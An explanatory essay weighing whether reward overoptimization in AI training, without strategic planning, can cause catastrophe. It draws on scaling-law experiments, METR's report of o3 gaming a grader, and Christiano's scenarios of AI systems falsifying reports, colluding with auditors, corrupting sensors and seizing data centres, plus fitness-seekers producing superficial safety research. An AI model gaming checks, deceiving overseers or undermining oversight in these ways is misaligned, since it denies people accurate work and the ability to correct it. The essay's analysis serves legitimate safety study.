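# Can reward overoptimization cause a catastrophe without strategic AI?

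## What reward overoptimization is and when it counts as non-strategic

In machine learning, reward overoptimization occurs when a system's measured score (the proxy reward) keeps rising during training while its results get worse by the standard people care about (the true reward). The two diverge because developers can rarely compute what they want. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train on something they can compute, and training reinforces whatever raises that score, helpful or not. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

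The best-studied case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chat assistants. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. It assigns each answer a score r, called the proxy reward. Under the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model), the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when answer 1 leads by one point. The developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score highly. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how too much of this optimization can produce long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, or strings of rare tokens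 that score well because of quirks in the reward model.

To say precisely what "too far" means, researchers need a measure of optimization pressure, and they usually use the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. This is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become since the start of training, averaged over the trained policy's answers. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a special case: if someone keeps sampling until an answer lands in some chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. If that probability was one in a thousand, the KL divergence is about 6.9 nats.

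The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Because the number of samples needed grows so steeply, developers who want more pressure use reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

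### The gold-model experiment

The foundational measurement of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true reward through a training run would take an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero.

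The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, then peaked and fell. With larger proxy models, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the height of the peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the benefit of adding data diminishes quickly.

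Policy size made little difference to overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, although a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's weak spots sooner. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization. The experiments compared only these two sizes, and later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. With these methods, the smallest policy got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the reverse when the judge was a language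 model that reasoned before giving its verdict. In a run of about 460 steps, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. With judges that answered directly, larger policies scored higher. The result for reasoning judges does not directly contradict the 2022 finding, because it is measured in steps rather than KL divergence, and a larger policy may move further in each step.

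Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that the gold reward in their experiments depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without this penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, which has the same effect as the standard remedy of stopping near the peak. At any given distance, it also raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

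Lambert says the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, but he cites no measurement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports penalized runs that remained stable, but those runs also moved only slightly from the starting policy, so they are equally consistent with the early-stopping explanation.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root has a theoretical basis. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method that moves K nats from a policy blind to those rewards can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. The fitted curves for the gold reward R are:

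- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast that gain erodes.

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the curve's slope, a − 2bd, is zero. The gold reward there is a²/(4b). It returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where a − bd is zero. This is twice the value of d at the peak, so the KL divergence, which is d squared, is 4 times as large.

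For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1. The gold reward returns to its starting level when log d = a/b. Between these two points log d increases by one, so d grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, and the KL divergence grows by a factor of e², about 7.4.

Suppose a best-of-n run peaks at a KL of 2 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 19 answers. It would lose its whole gain by 8 nats, the best of about 8,100. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives around 10 nats as the typical distance before the true objective starts to fall, in settings such as summarization. On the fitted curve, such a run would lose its whole gain at about 74 nats. A small overshoot loses little of the gain. Even at twice the peak's KL, 83% of the peak gain remains under the best-of-n formula and 92% under the reinforcement learning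 formula. Once the whole gain is lost, further optimization makes the tuned policy worse than the untuned one by the gold standard.

These formulas describe the data only over the range that the researchers measured. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Under both formulas, gold reward falls without limit as d grows, but no experiment went far enough to test this. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the direct methods they studied, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

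KL divergence has its own limits as a measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, about ten times as much on Lambert's reading in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. More worryingly, Gao and colleagues note in passing that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while using hardly any KL. A low KL therefore shows that the policy's probabilities have moved little on average, but not that its worst behaviour has stayed the same.

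### Why the true reward falls, and how this differs from overfitting

Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Picking answers with a high proxy reward then selects for true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. Under these assumptions, the average true reward keeps rising as the proxy reward rises.

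Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to optimization pushing the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The correlations the reward model learned no longer hold for these answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy then learns to write answers so long that the extra words add nothing or do damage.

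Overoptimization resembles ordinary overfitting but has a different cause. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples, so its score on the same measure rises on those examples and falls on new ones. In overoptimization, according to Lambert, the policy really does get better at the proxy, even on held-out prompts, and the problem is the proxy itself. Testing on new examples, the usual check for overfitting, therefore won't reveal overoptimization if the developer scores those examples with the same reward model.

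Overfitting and overoptimization are not entirely separate. Gao and colleagues point out that one can treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. A reward model that has overfitted a small dataset is also one cause of overoptimization in the policy.

### Three grades of failure

Reward overoptimization does not require a system with intentions. A failure counts as non-strategic when the system has no plan against its overseers and no aim beyond what training reinforced. Best-of-n sampling can produce such a failure because it selects among a policy's answers without changing the policy. Gao and colleagues report the answers selected at different values of n for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado,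 with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored well on both, so results for a single question can differ from the average trend. The same policy wrote all of these answers, and the tornado was selected entirely because of the reward model's error and the size of the search. Reinforcement learning does change the policy, but Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

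In deliberate reward hacking, the system exploits the way someone scores a task even though it can tell that this is not what the person wanted, but it has no longer-term aim in doing so. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example from METR's own tests. Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. It did not hide the trick, which it had described in its code comments.

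A scheming system hides misaligned long-term aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. For example, it might get high scores throughout training, cheating if necessary, so that training doesn't change its real objectives before it can act on them. METR raises this scenario as a risk, but the cheating it observed was open.

Researchers dispute the boundary between non-strategic failure and deliberate reward hacking, partly because they use the term "reward hacking" differently. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it as optimization of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers both the tornado and o3's program. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise treats overoptimization as a form of reward hacking. *Confusion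 around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the term covers both gaming a task when the model is in use and exploiting a faulty reward in training. A model can game a task in use without ever having exploited a faulty reward in training.

The ten answers of "no" are also weaker evidence about what the model knew than they seem. On other tasks o3 reliably judged that its exploits did match the user's intention, and METR's count of reward hacking included some runs in which the model searched for answer files that did not exist. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a shift over time from exploits that systems found by accident to exploits that follow explicit reasoning about the grader. That description seems right for the two extremes, but some systems have only a partial grasp of what their users want,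 and whether they knew an exploit was unwanted may have no definite answer.

### From lost quality to catastrophe

A catastrophe is an outcome that is far worse than never having deployed the system and is hard or impossible to reverse. Wordy answers and a wrong riddle are far less serious. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe formally and says that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

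We cannot tell from the gold curve whether this will remain so. Its zero is the starting policy's average score, so a policy that falls back to zero is, on average, as good as it was before tuning. The curve does not compare the policy with having no system at all. The policies in the experiment also answered isolated prompts and nobody acted on their answers, so one bad answer could not make the next situation worse. The gold standard was itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation that the design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually intend. A fault in that gap could escape the labellers.

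The experiment shows that true reward can fall while measured reward rises, in systems that do no planning. The open question is whether this decline only lowers the quality of the output or can lead to a catastrophe once people rely on such systems and act on what they produce.

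## The view that overoptimization is visible and corrects itself

Some researchers regard reward overoptimization as an ordinary engineering fault, which someone will notice and fix before it does lasting harm. The strongest case for this rests on four premises:

1. The decline is gradual, so people have time to react.
2. It shows in the output, so the people using the system can tell that something is wrong.
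3. Developers know how to control it.
4. Whoever deploys the system loses by leaving the fault in place, and so has a reason to fix it.

The argument needs all of its premises. A company may leave a visible fault in place, even with a known remedy, if it profits from the fault, and even a well-motivated developer can't fix a fault that nobody sees. If one premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though this doesn't mean one will happen.

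### A gradual decline

The gold-model experiments give some support to the idea of a gradual decline, since a developer who stops somewhat past the peak loses little of the gain.

This view also requires deployment to be gradual. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest argument that it will be. They argue that organizations hand over consequential work in stages, and that a system has to prove reliable where mistakes do little harm before anyone trusts it where they could do serious harm. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do.

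Self-driving cars show how slow this can be. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the cars again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

The premise would be false if quality fell faster than people checked it, or if one bad action could do great damage while average quality still looked fine. It would also be false if AI were adopted faster than oversight could keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators might then be unable to intervene until it was too late. As of April 2025, they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they called the adoption rate a key metric to track.

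Introducing a system in stages also protects people only if the tests at each stage measure the right thing. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a later paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that completes 95 of 100 tasks correctly may fail on a different five each time, and a test of accuracy alone would not reveal this.

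### Faults that show in the output

Developers already have a routine for fixing faults they can see, which AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). They train an agent and watch what it does. If it does something they didn't want, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In one of his examples, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of following the course. Its developers could add waypoints to the reward or remove the targets that kept the boat circling.

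In the discussion of the post, a reader doubted that this would be enough for systems that write papers and code, since papers and code can look good without working. Byrnes answered that unhappy users would prompt the same debugging, because people can check that code works before they reward the system. They don't need to understand how it works, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. For longer projects, he suggested delaying the reward. Someone could give an AI $100,000 of seed capital and reward it only after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account and then spending a year looking for law-breaking or other "funny business". The reader replied that having people grade the results would lose much of the value of automation, and that such a loose instruction would be full of loopholes. Byrnes's proposal also requires a system that can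 learn from very infrequent rewards, which he expects developers to build anyway.

Byrnes expects debugging to fail catastrophically once an AI plans well enough to treat its developers' ability to shut it down as an obstacle. That failure would be strategic, so it doesn't show that debugging would fail on systems that don't plan against their overseers. But he also mentions a limit that doesn't depend on strategy. If people never realize that the output is bad, they have no reason to start debugging, and the fault won't stop the product from making money.

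The output therefore has to look bad to someone, either immediately or when its consequences appear. The second premise is false if output can look good, earn its reward and never visibly fail.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples falls between a visible failure and a hidden one. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when validated internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know when a prediction would have been useful. The cause was a mistake in the data, not overoptimization, but the result was similar in that the tool performed poorly despite a good score. The developer's tests missed the fault, but hospitals could expose it by checking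 the tool's alerts against which patients turned out to have sepsis. Someone who takes an AI system's advice on a career or an investment strategy may never find out so clearly whether the advice was good.

### A known control

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses the comparison of AI to a genie that grants wishes literally and unhelpfully. He accepts that developers nearly always optimize a proxy, but he says this problem is familiar throughout machine learning and has well-understood solutions, and he finds it hard to believe that it will prove insurmountable. He writes, "Often protecting against over-optimization amounts to tuning a single hyperparameter." Readers have quoted this sentence to dispute it.

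A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose rather than one the model learns, such as the length of training in early stopping or the strength of a penalty, like the one on KL divergence, in regularization. Developers typically hold back some of their data and pick the value that gives the lowest error on it.

Barak treats overfitting and overoptimization as one general problem, but held-back data don't reveal overoptimization if the same reward model scores them. A single setting may well be enough to prevent the damage, but to choose it, developers need a measure of the true reward that is more trustworthy than the proxy, as the gold model was in the experiments. Without one, they don't know which setting to use, and the third premise fails.

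One reader of Barak's post objected that no well-understood family of solutions exists for AI at or above human level. The reader added that researchers' current plans tend to carry a "safety tax", meaning that they make a system less competitive, so developers might not use them even if they worked. The reader agreed, however, that the problem can be solved. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, predicts only that nobody will solve it in time.

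Barak and this reader were partly talking about different problems. The reader meant alignment in general, which includes systems that pursue goals of their own. Barak discusses that case separately, under the heading "paperclip maximizer" (an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips), and considers it unlikely. But the point about cost also applies to plain overoptimization, because stopping early means accepting a lower proxy reward, which is a real sacrifice for a developer whose customers judge products by the proxy.

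Another defence in the same discussion is that an optimizer without constraints would be useless before it became dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. This is convincing for a boat that spins in circles, but less so when a proxy tracks the real goal closely enough to make the system useful on most days.

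Narayanan and Kapoor also list controls that work even if the reward is wrong. Operators can monitor a system while it runs, give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. These measures limit the damage from a bad proxy, but a circuit breaker responds only to quantities that someone has chosen to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of having a person approve every action. They argue that in most cases, either the reviewer ends up approving actions without real scrutiny or the business loses to a less careful competitor.

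### What the deployer stands to lose

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their main evidence is again self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla was facing lawsuits. They believe poor safety helped cause the commercial failures at Cruise and Uber, although four companies are a small sample.

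They also describe industries in which the market did not penalize carelessness. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies competed by cutting safety while other people bore the cost, until regulation made the companies pay it.

Social media is the most awkward case for this view, and Narayanan and Kapoor raise it themselves. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more heavily. Market forces were arguably not enough to align revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. One reason is that researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds have done, whereas investigators can usually trace a car crash to its cause. Another is that a company selling advertising earns money from attention, so it may not see a feed that maximizes clicks at users' expense as faulty. Narayanan and Kapoor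 expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

The fourth premise is therefore false wherever the harm from a fault falls on outsiders, or nobody can trace it to the product. It can also fail if the company suffers the consequences too late. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one company's AI agent controlling almost every consumer device and causing a catastrophic loss of data. The company's eventual bankruptcy would not undo that loss. They regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

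They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. They also expect AI to cause serious harms short of catastrophe, such as greater inequality and a loss of social trust.

### Correction across a whole society

A single developer or company could fix each of the faults discussed so far. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a failure of society, in which AI pursues what can be measured so effectively that people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they want. A LessWrong critique of this story raises three objections, though its author calls none of them decisive.

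The critic first argues from historical precedent that people try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives answers they don't want, and stop using it there. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. A commenter replied that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he was free to ignore. A system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone has looked at its plan.

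The critic's second objection is that if such a failure builds up gradually, signs of it should appear long before AI reaches human level, and the critic saw none at the end of the 2010s. Commenters suggested two possible signs: unfairness in automated classifiers, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that feeds trained to maximize clicks make people more predictable by changing their views. Neither settles the matter, since the effects of social media remain in dispute. An observation from the 2010s is also weak evidence about systems deployed since then.

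The last objection is that measurement may matter no more than the other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for huge datasets or its difficulty in learning what causes what. For example, economists have at most a few hundred data points on a country's GDP, so AI might advance macroeconomics more slowly than microeconomics, and one could imagine that leading to disaster too. This objection seems the weakest of the three, because people can see that a system performs badly when it lacks data, as it usually does, while a system that optimizes the wrong measure appears to perform well.

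Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, gives a different reason to doubt a long decline. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he argues that intermediate scenarios, in which AI is useful but slowly leads society astray, are unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he says, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the harm from things like click-maximization on Facebook. If they have already lost the power to undo such harm, the situation will get worse until they have lost nearly all control over the future. He allows for one mixed outcome, in which AI takes over some countries while others stay under human control.

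Shulman's argument makes a long, slow decline less likely, but it doesn't settle which of the two extremes a society will reach. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, was somewhat more optimistic in the same discussion. He expected people to avoid this failure by default because better AI could also improve human reasoning. Christiano himself thought people would most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, and he accepted that the period of decline might be brief.

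The commenter SoerenMind questioned the first half of Shulman's argument, saying that fairly well-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to improve alignment, just as they do in other work. The plan is most plausible if people can check the solutions these systems propose. But in that case, SoerenMind argued, supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place.

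## The view that overoptimization compounds into lasting harm

The opposing view concerns work that is harder to check. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano distinguishes goals that people can measure within a short time from goals they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will win his vote. Neither method will help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because that requires somebody to understand the question.

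Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this bias, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try by hand. One of his examples is law enforcement, where reported crimes and complaints are easy to count but prevented crimes are not.

### Patching the measure

Suppose a police force uses an AI system to reduce complaints and make residents report feeling safer. A wide enough search for ways to do this will find some that prevent crime and others that only improve the numbers, such as hiding information about police failures or discouraging people from complaining.

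*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Sam Clarke, 2020) gives an example of overoptimization without AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its measures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first. Later, officers underreported crime, and they targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to make themselves look active. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures, which Clarke takes from a podcast, show that reported crime had become inaccurate, but not that crime rose. Clarke thinks CompStat may still have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, since departments introduced other successful reforms at the same time.

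When people notice a trick like this, they improve the measure or forbid the method. The police force might start asking hospitals about assaults as well as counting reports at the station. Christiano expects such patches to work for a while. But the system then searches for ways to do well on the new measure, and he expects it eventually to do so by creating a false sense of security and manipulating or coercing citizens.

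Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, found the repeated patching reassuring. He argued that a system told to reduce crime might make the crime report form longer, and people would quickly realize why reports had dropped. The system would have to fail and be corrected many times before it found a trick nobody noticed, and after several public failures people would hesitate to rely on such systems. This is plausible for the early rounds. But each round of patching removes tricks that people can see, so even if no system intends to hide anything, the tricks that survive are increasingly the ones people can't see.

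In Christiano's account, patching eventually becomes too complicated for people, so they hand it to other AI systems. These systems also learn by trial and error, so they too need a measurable target, perhaps over a longer period. For the police, the target might be the number of faults that auditors find in a year. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* adds that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may also take over understanding a field and applying AI to it. People can still discuss the future they want, but their discussions have less and less effect on what happens.

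He expects many people to sense that things have gone wrong, but he doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees. Some will campaign for reform without knowing quite what to change. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. People really will get richer for a while, and well-informed observers will disagree about whether the purposes that AI systems serve in practice are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

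Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make any of this worse. He argued that people and organizations have always optimized what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to be weak at pursuing such goals. He was predicting what is most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which mostly works by trying many things and doing more of what succeeds. If AI became as good at helping people think as it is at improving what they measure, the first step of his argument would no longer hold.

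### A failure that looks fine on video

The essay's second half is about systems that learn to seek influence during training, so it concerns strategic AI. Some readers conflated the two halves, and Christiano explained in the comments what he would expect if specifying goals were the only problem.

He didn't expect AI to kill people in the short term. Developers could train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and nobody would approve a video of a massacre. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. In the policing example, the footage would show calm streets without revealing the harmful way they had been made calm.

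Shulman, who had doubts about a long decline, pointed out that Christiano had written about systems that get good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of doing this pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize. He thought this protection would break down eventually, but "quite late".

He also said that the essay's first half was misleading about timing. It ends with humanity spreading through the stars, with its current values only one weak influence among many, but he expected the situation to get worse quickly, with perhaps a year between the loss of control and an open takeover by AI. He focused on this period because it includes the last moments when people could still do something, and he thought it would be far too late once there were robot armies.

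This puts more weight on speed than the essay does, and it changes what proponents of the first view have to show. People have many chances to notice and respond to a decline that takes decades, but few if it takes a year or two, and in that case the evidence they see looks good throughout.

### Why people might not be able to go back

A failure that people could reverse would not be a catastrophe. Clarke gives five reasons why people might not take back control once they realized something was wrong. Competition, lobbying and honest disagreement delay a fix. Dependence on AI and opposition from the AI systems can then make the loss of control permanent.

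Competition can push people to use a harmful system even when they understand the problem. A police chief may know that a predictive algorithm is biased against people of colour, but hiring staff to think through fairness costs money, and if reported crime rises, the chief's career suffers. Shah questioned this example, saying that people might still prefer the algorithm after careful thought if it reduces both crime and costs. Clarke accepted the point but added that using an algorithm now, even for good reasons, may entrench it and set a precedent for more capable systems that would do more harm.

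Companies that profit from these systems will lobby to keep them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules. The systems' defenders also have an advantage in honest disagreements, because they can point to measurements while critics may have only a vague sense that life has got worse. For example, a critic of the police has little evidence to cite if complaints are down and residents say they feel safe.

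To explain dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would try to modify the grid and refute the research, but they would hardly give up electricity. Dependence on AI could go further, because people might stop learning the skills they would need to replace it. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close to save money.

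How an AI system might oppose correction depends on how general it is. Clarke describes an AI police service that has to minimize complaints before the end of the day. It has no reason to run a long campaign to persuade citizens that complaining is useless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't file complaints. This would make the complaint count worthless as a warning, even though the system had no plan to stay in power. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals. These actions would require planning against the people trying to change it, so they fall outside non-strategic failure.

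Clarke finds three historical precedents:

- **Climate change:** Competition, lobbying and disagreement delayed action until some of the damage was irreversible, although physics made it so.
- **Agriculture:** Farming arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years. Farming societies displaced foragers because they had more people, and once their populations had grown they couldn't go back.
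- **The colonization of New Zealand:** Māori tribes gained individually by trading land for guns and tools, but the land gave the British the means to take more. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

Shah thought the New Zealand case fitted surprisingly well, but it is a better model for strategic AI than for overoptimization, because the British settlers had their own aims and plans and pursued them through broken agreements, confiscation and war. Agriculture is the closest match to a non-strategic failure, since nobody had to plan the trap. Clarke calls the historical evidence "far from decisive" and suggests looking for cases where these mechanisms did not lock anything in, which a list of precedents leaves out.

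### A society that keeps fixing the problem

Christiano returned to the subject in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which shows how people could fix every fault they find and still fail. Society in the story handles AI more competently than he expects, and the problem of systems learning unintended goals is surprisingly small, but alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he thinks likely. He puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points, so he doesn't offer it as his prediction.

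In this scenario, AI runs factories, designs robots and advises investors. People soon can't judge a factory design by looking at it, so they judge by results. Some of the early results are reported falsely. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme because the balance on paper keeps rising. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have reported a city's fall, then let the enemy take the city.

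People fix each of these faults sensibly. They train the adviser with a large penalty if an investment later turns out to be a fraud, audit the auditors, and watch the city by satellite. The systems learn that early figures are only a sign of the real goal, which also requires that nothing look suspicious a year later. This works for a long time, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

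Meanwhile the automated economy becomes incomprehensible. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, and chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut everything down, but good forecasts show that a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People also train AI watchdogs to warn of hidden dangers, but the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and eventually nobody can distinguish real warnings from bogus ones. Skeptical auditors always say there is a problem, but they can't demonstrate it in a way people understand.

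In the end, AI systems corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The experts aren't surprised, because they could only improve the sensors by thinking of new dangers themselves, and human thought was too slow.

This ending goes beyond what Christiano said about his earlier essay, in which he expected people to avoid the most overt failures for a long time. The systems still pursue only what training rewarded, which is making things look good in the reports. But they carry out a coordinated attack on the means of oversight, so the failure is strategic by the end. Christiano notes that some researchers would find it very implausible for the systems to keep this goal rather than pick up others. The long middle of the story doesn't depend on an attack. People lose the ability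 to tell whether they are safe while each system does what its rewards encouraged.

Christiano guesses that AI would take between 3 and 30 years to turn a somewhat strange world into a completely transformed one, and he sets the story near the fast end. He finds slower versions much less frightening, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

### Potemkin work

The most recent version of the argument is about AI systems that do AI research. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Alex Mallen considers AIs whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluations. He calls such motives fitness-seeking, a term he introduced in Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers*. A system with these motives does good work only where someone might check it. If developers use it for safety research, they may get papers and plans that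 look excellent but are worth little, which Mallen compares to a Potemkin village.

This is dangerous because some research is easier to check than other research. Work on making AI more capable largely consists of running experiments and seeing whether scores on fairly realistic tests go up. Safety research and strategy often deal with situations that haven't occurred yet, so developers may have no such scores. Poor work therefore slows safety research more than capability research. Developers could reach a period of very rapid AI progress with plans they trust too much, or with no idea whether to trust them.

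Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* likewise treats evaluating research that people can't test or formally check as a separate requirement from preventing scheming. The problem would remain even if the system were honest and had no hidden aims.

Mallen also considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers, for three reasons. They tend to lack ambition, so developers can easily give them what they want, such as a high score. Each copy cares only about its own current task, so it would report another copy's cheating if that earned a reward. And they are usually easy to notice at first, because they can't wait for a better opportunity and have little reason to worry about people catching them later. He makes a partial exception for systems that want to remain in use, since they have a reason to hide their faults.

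Mallen concedes that these failures are visible, which supports the opposing view, but doubts that visibility will be enough to prevent lasting harm. The misbehaviour may never look serious enough to make developers stop and find out how to avoid it. A laboratory could also know that a system tends to cut corners and still have no way to tell a thousand pages of good safety research from a thousand pages of bad.

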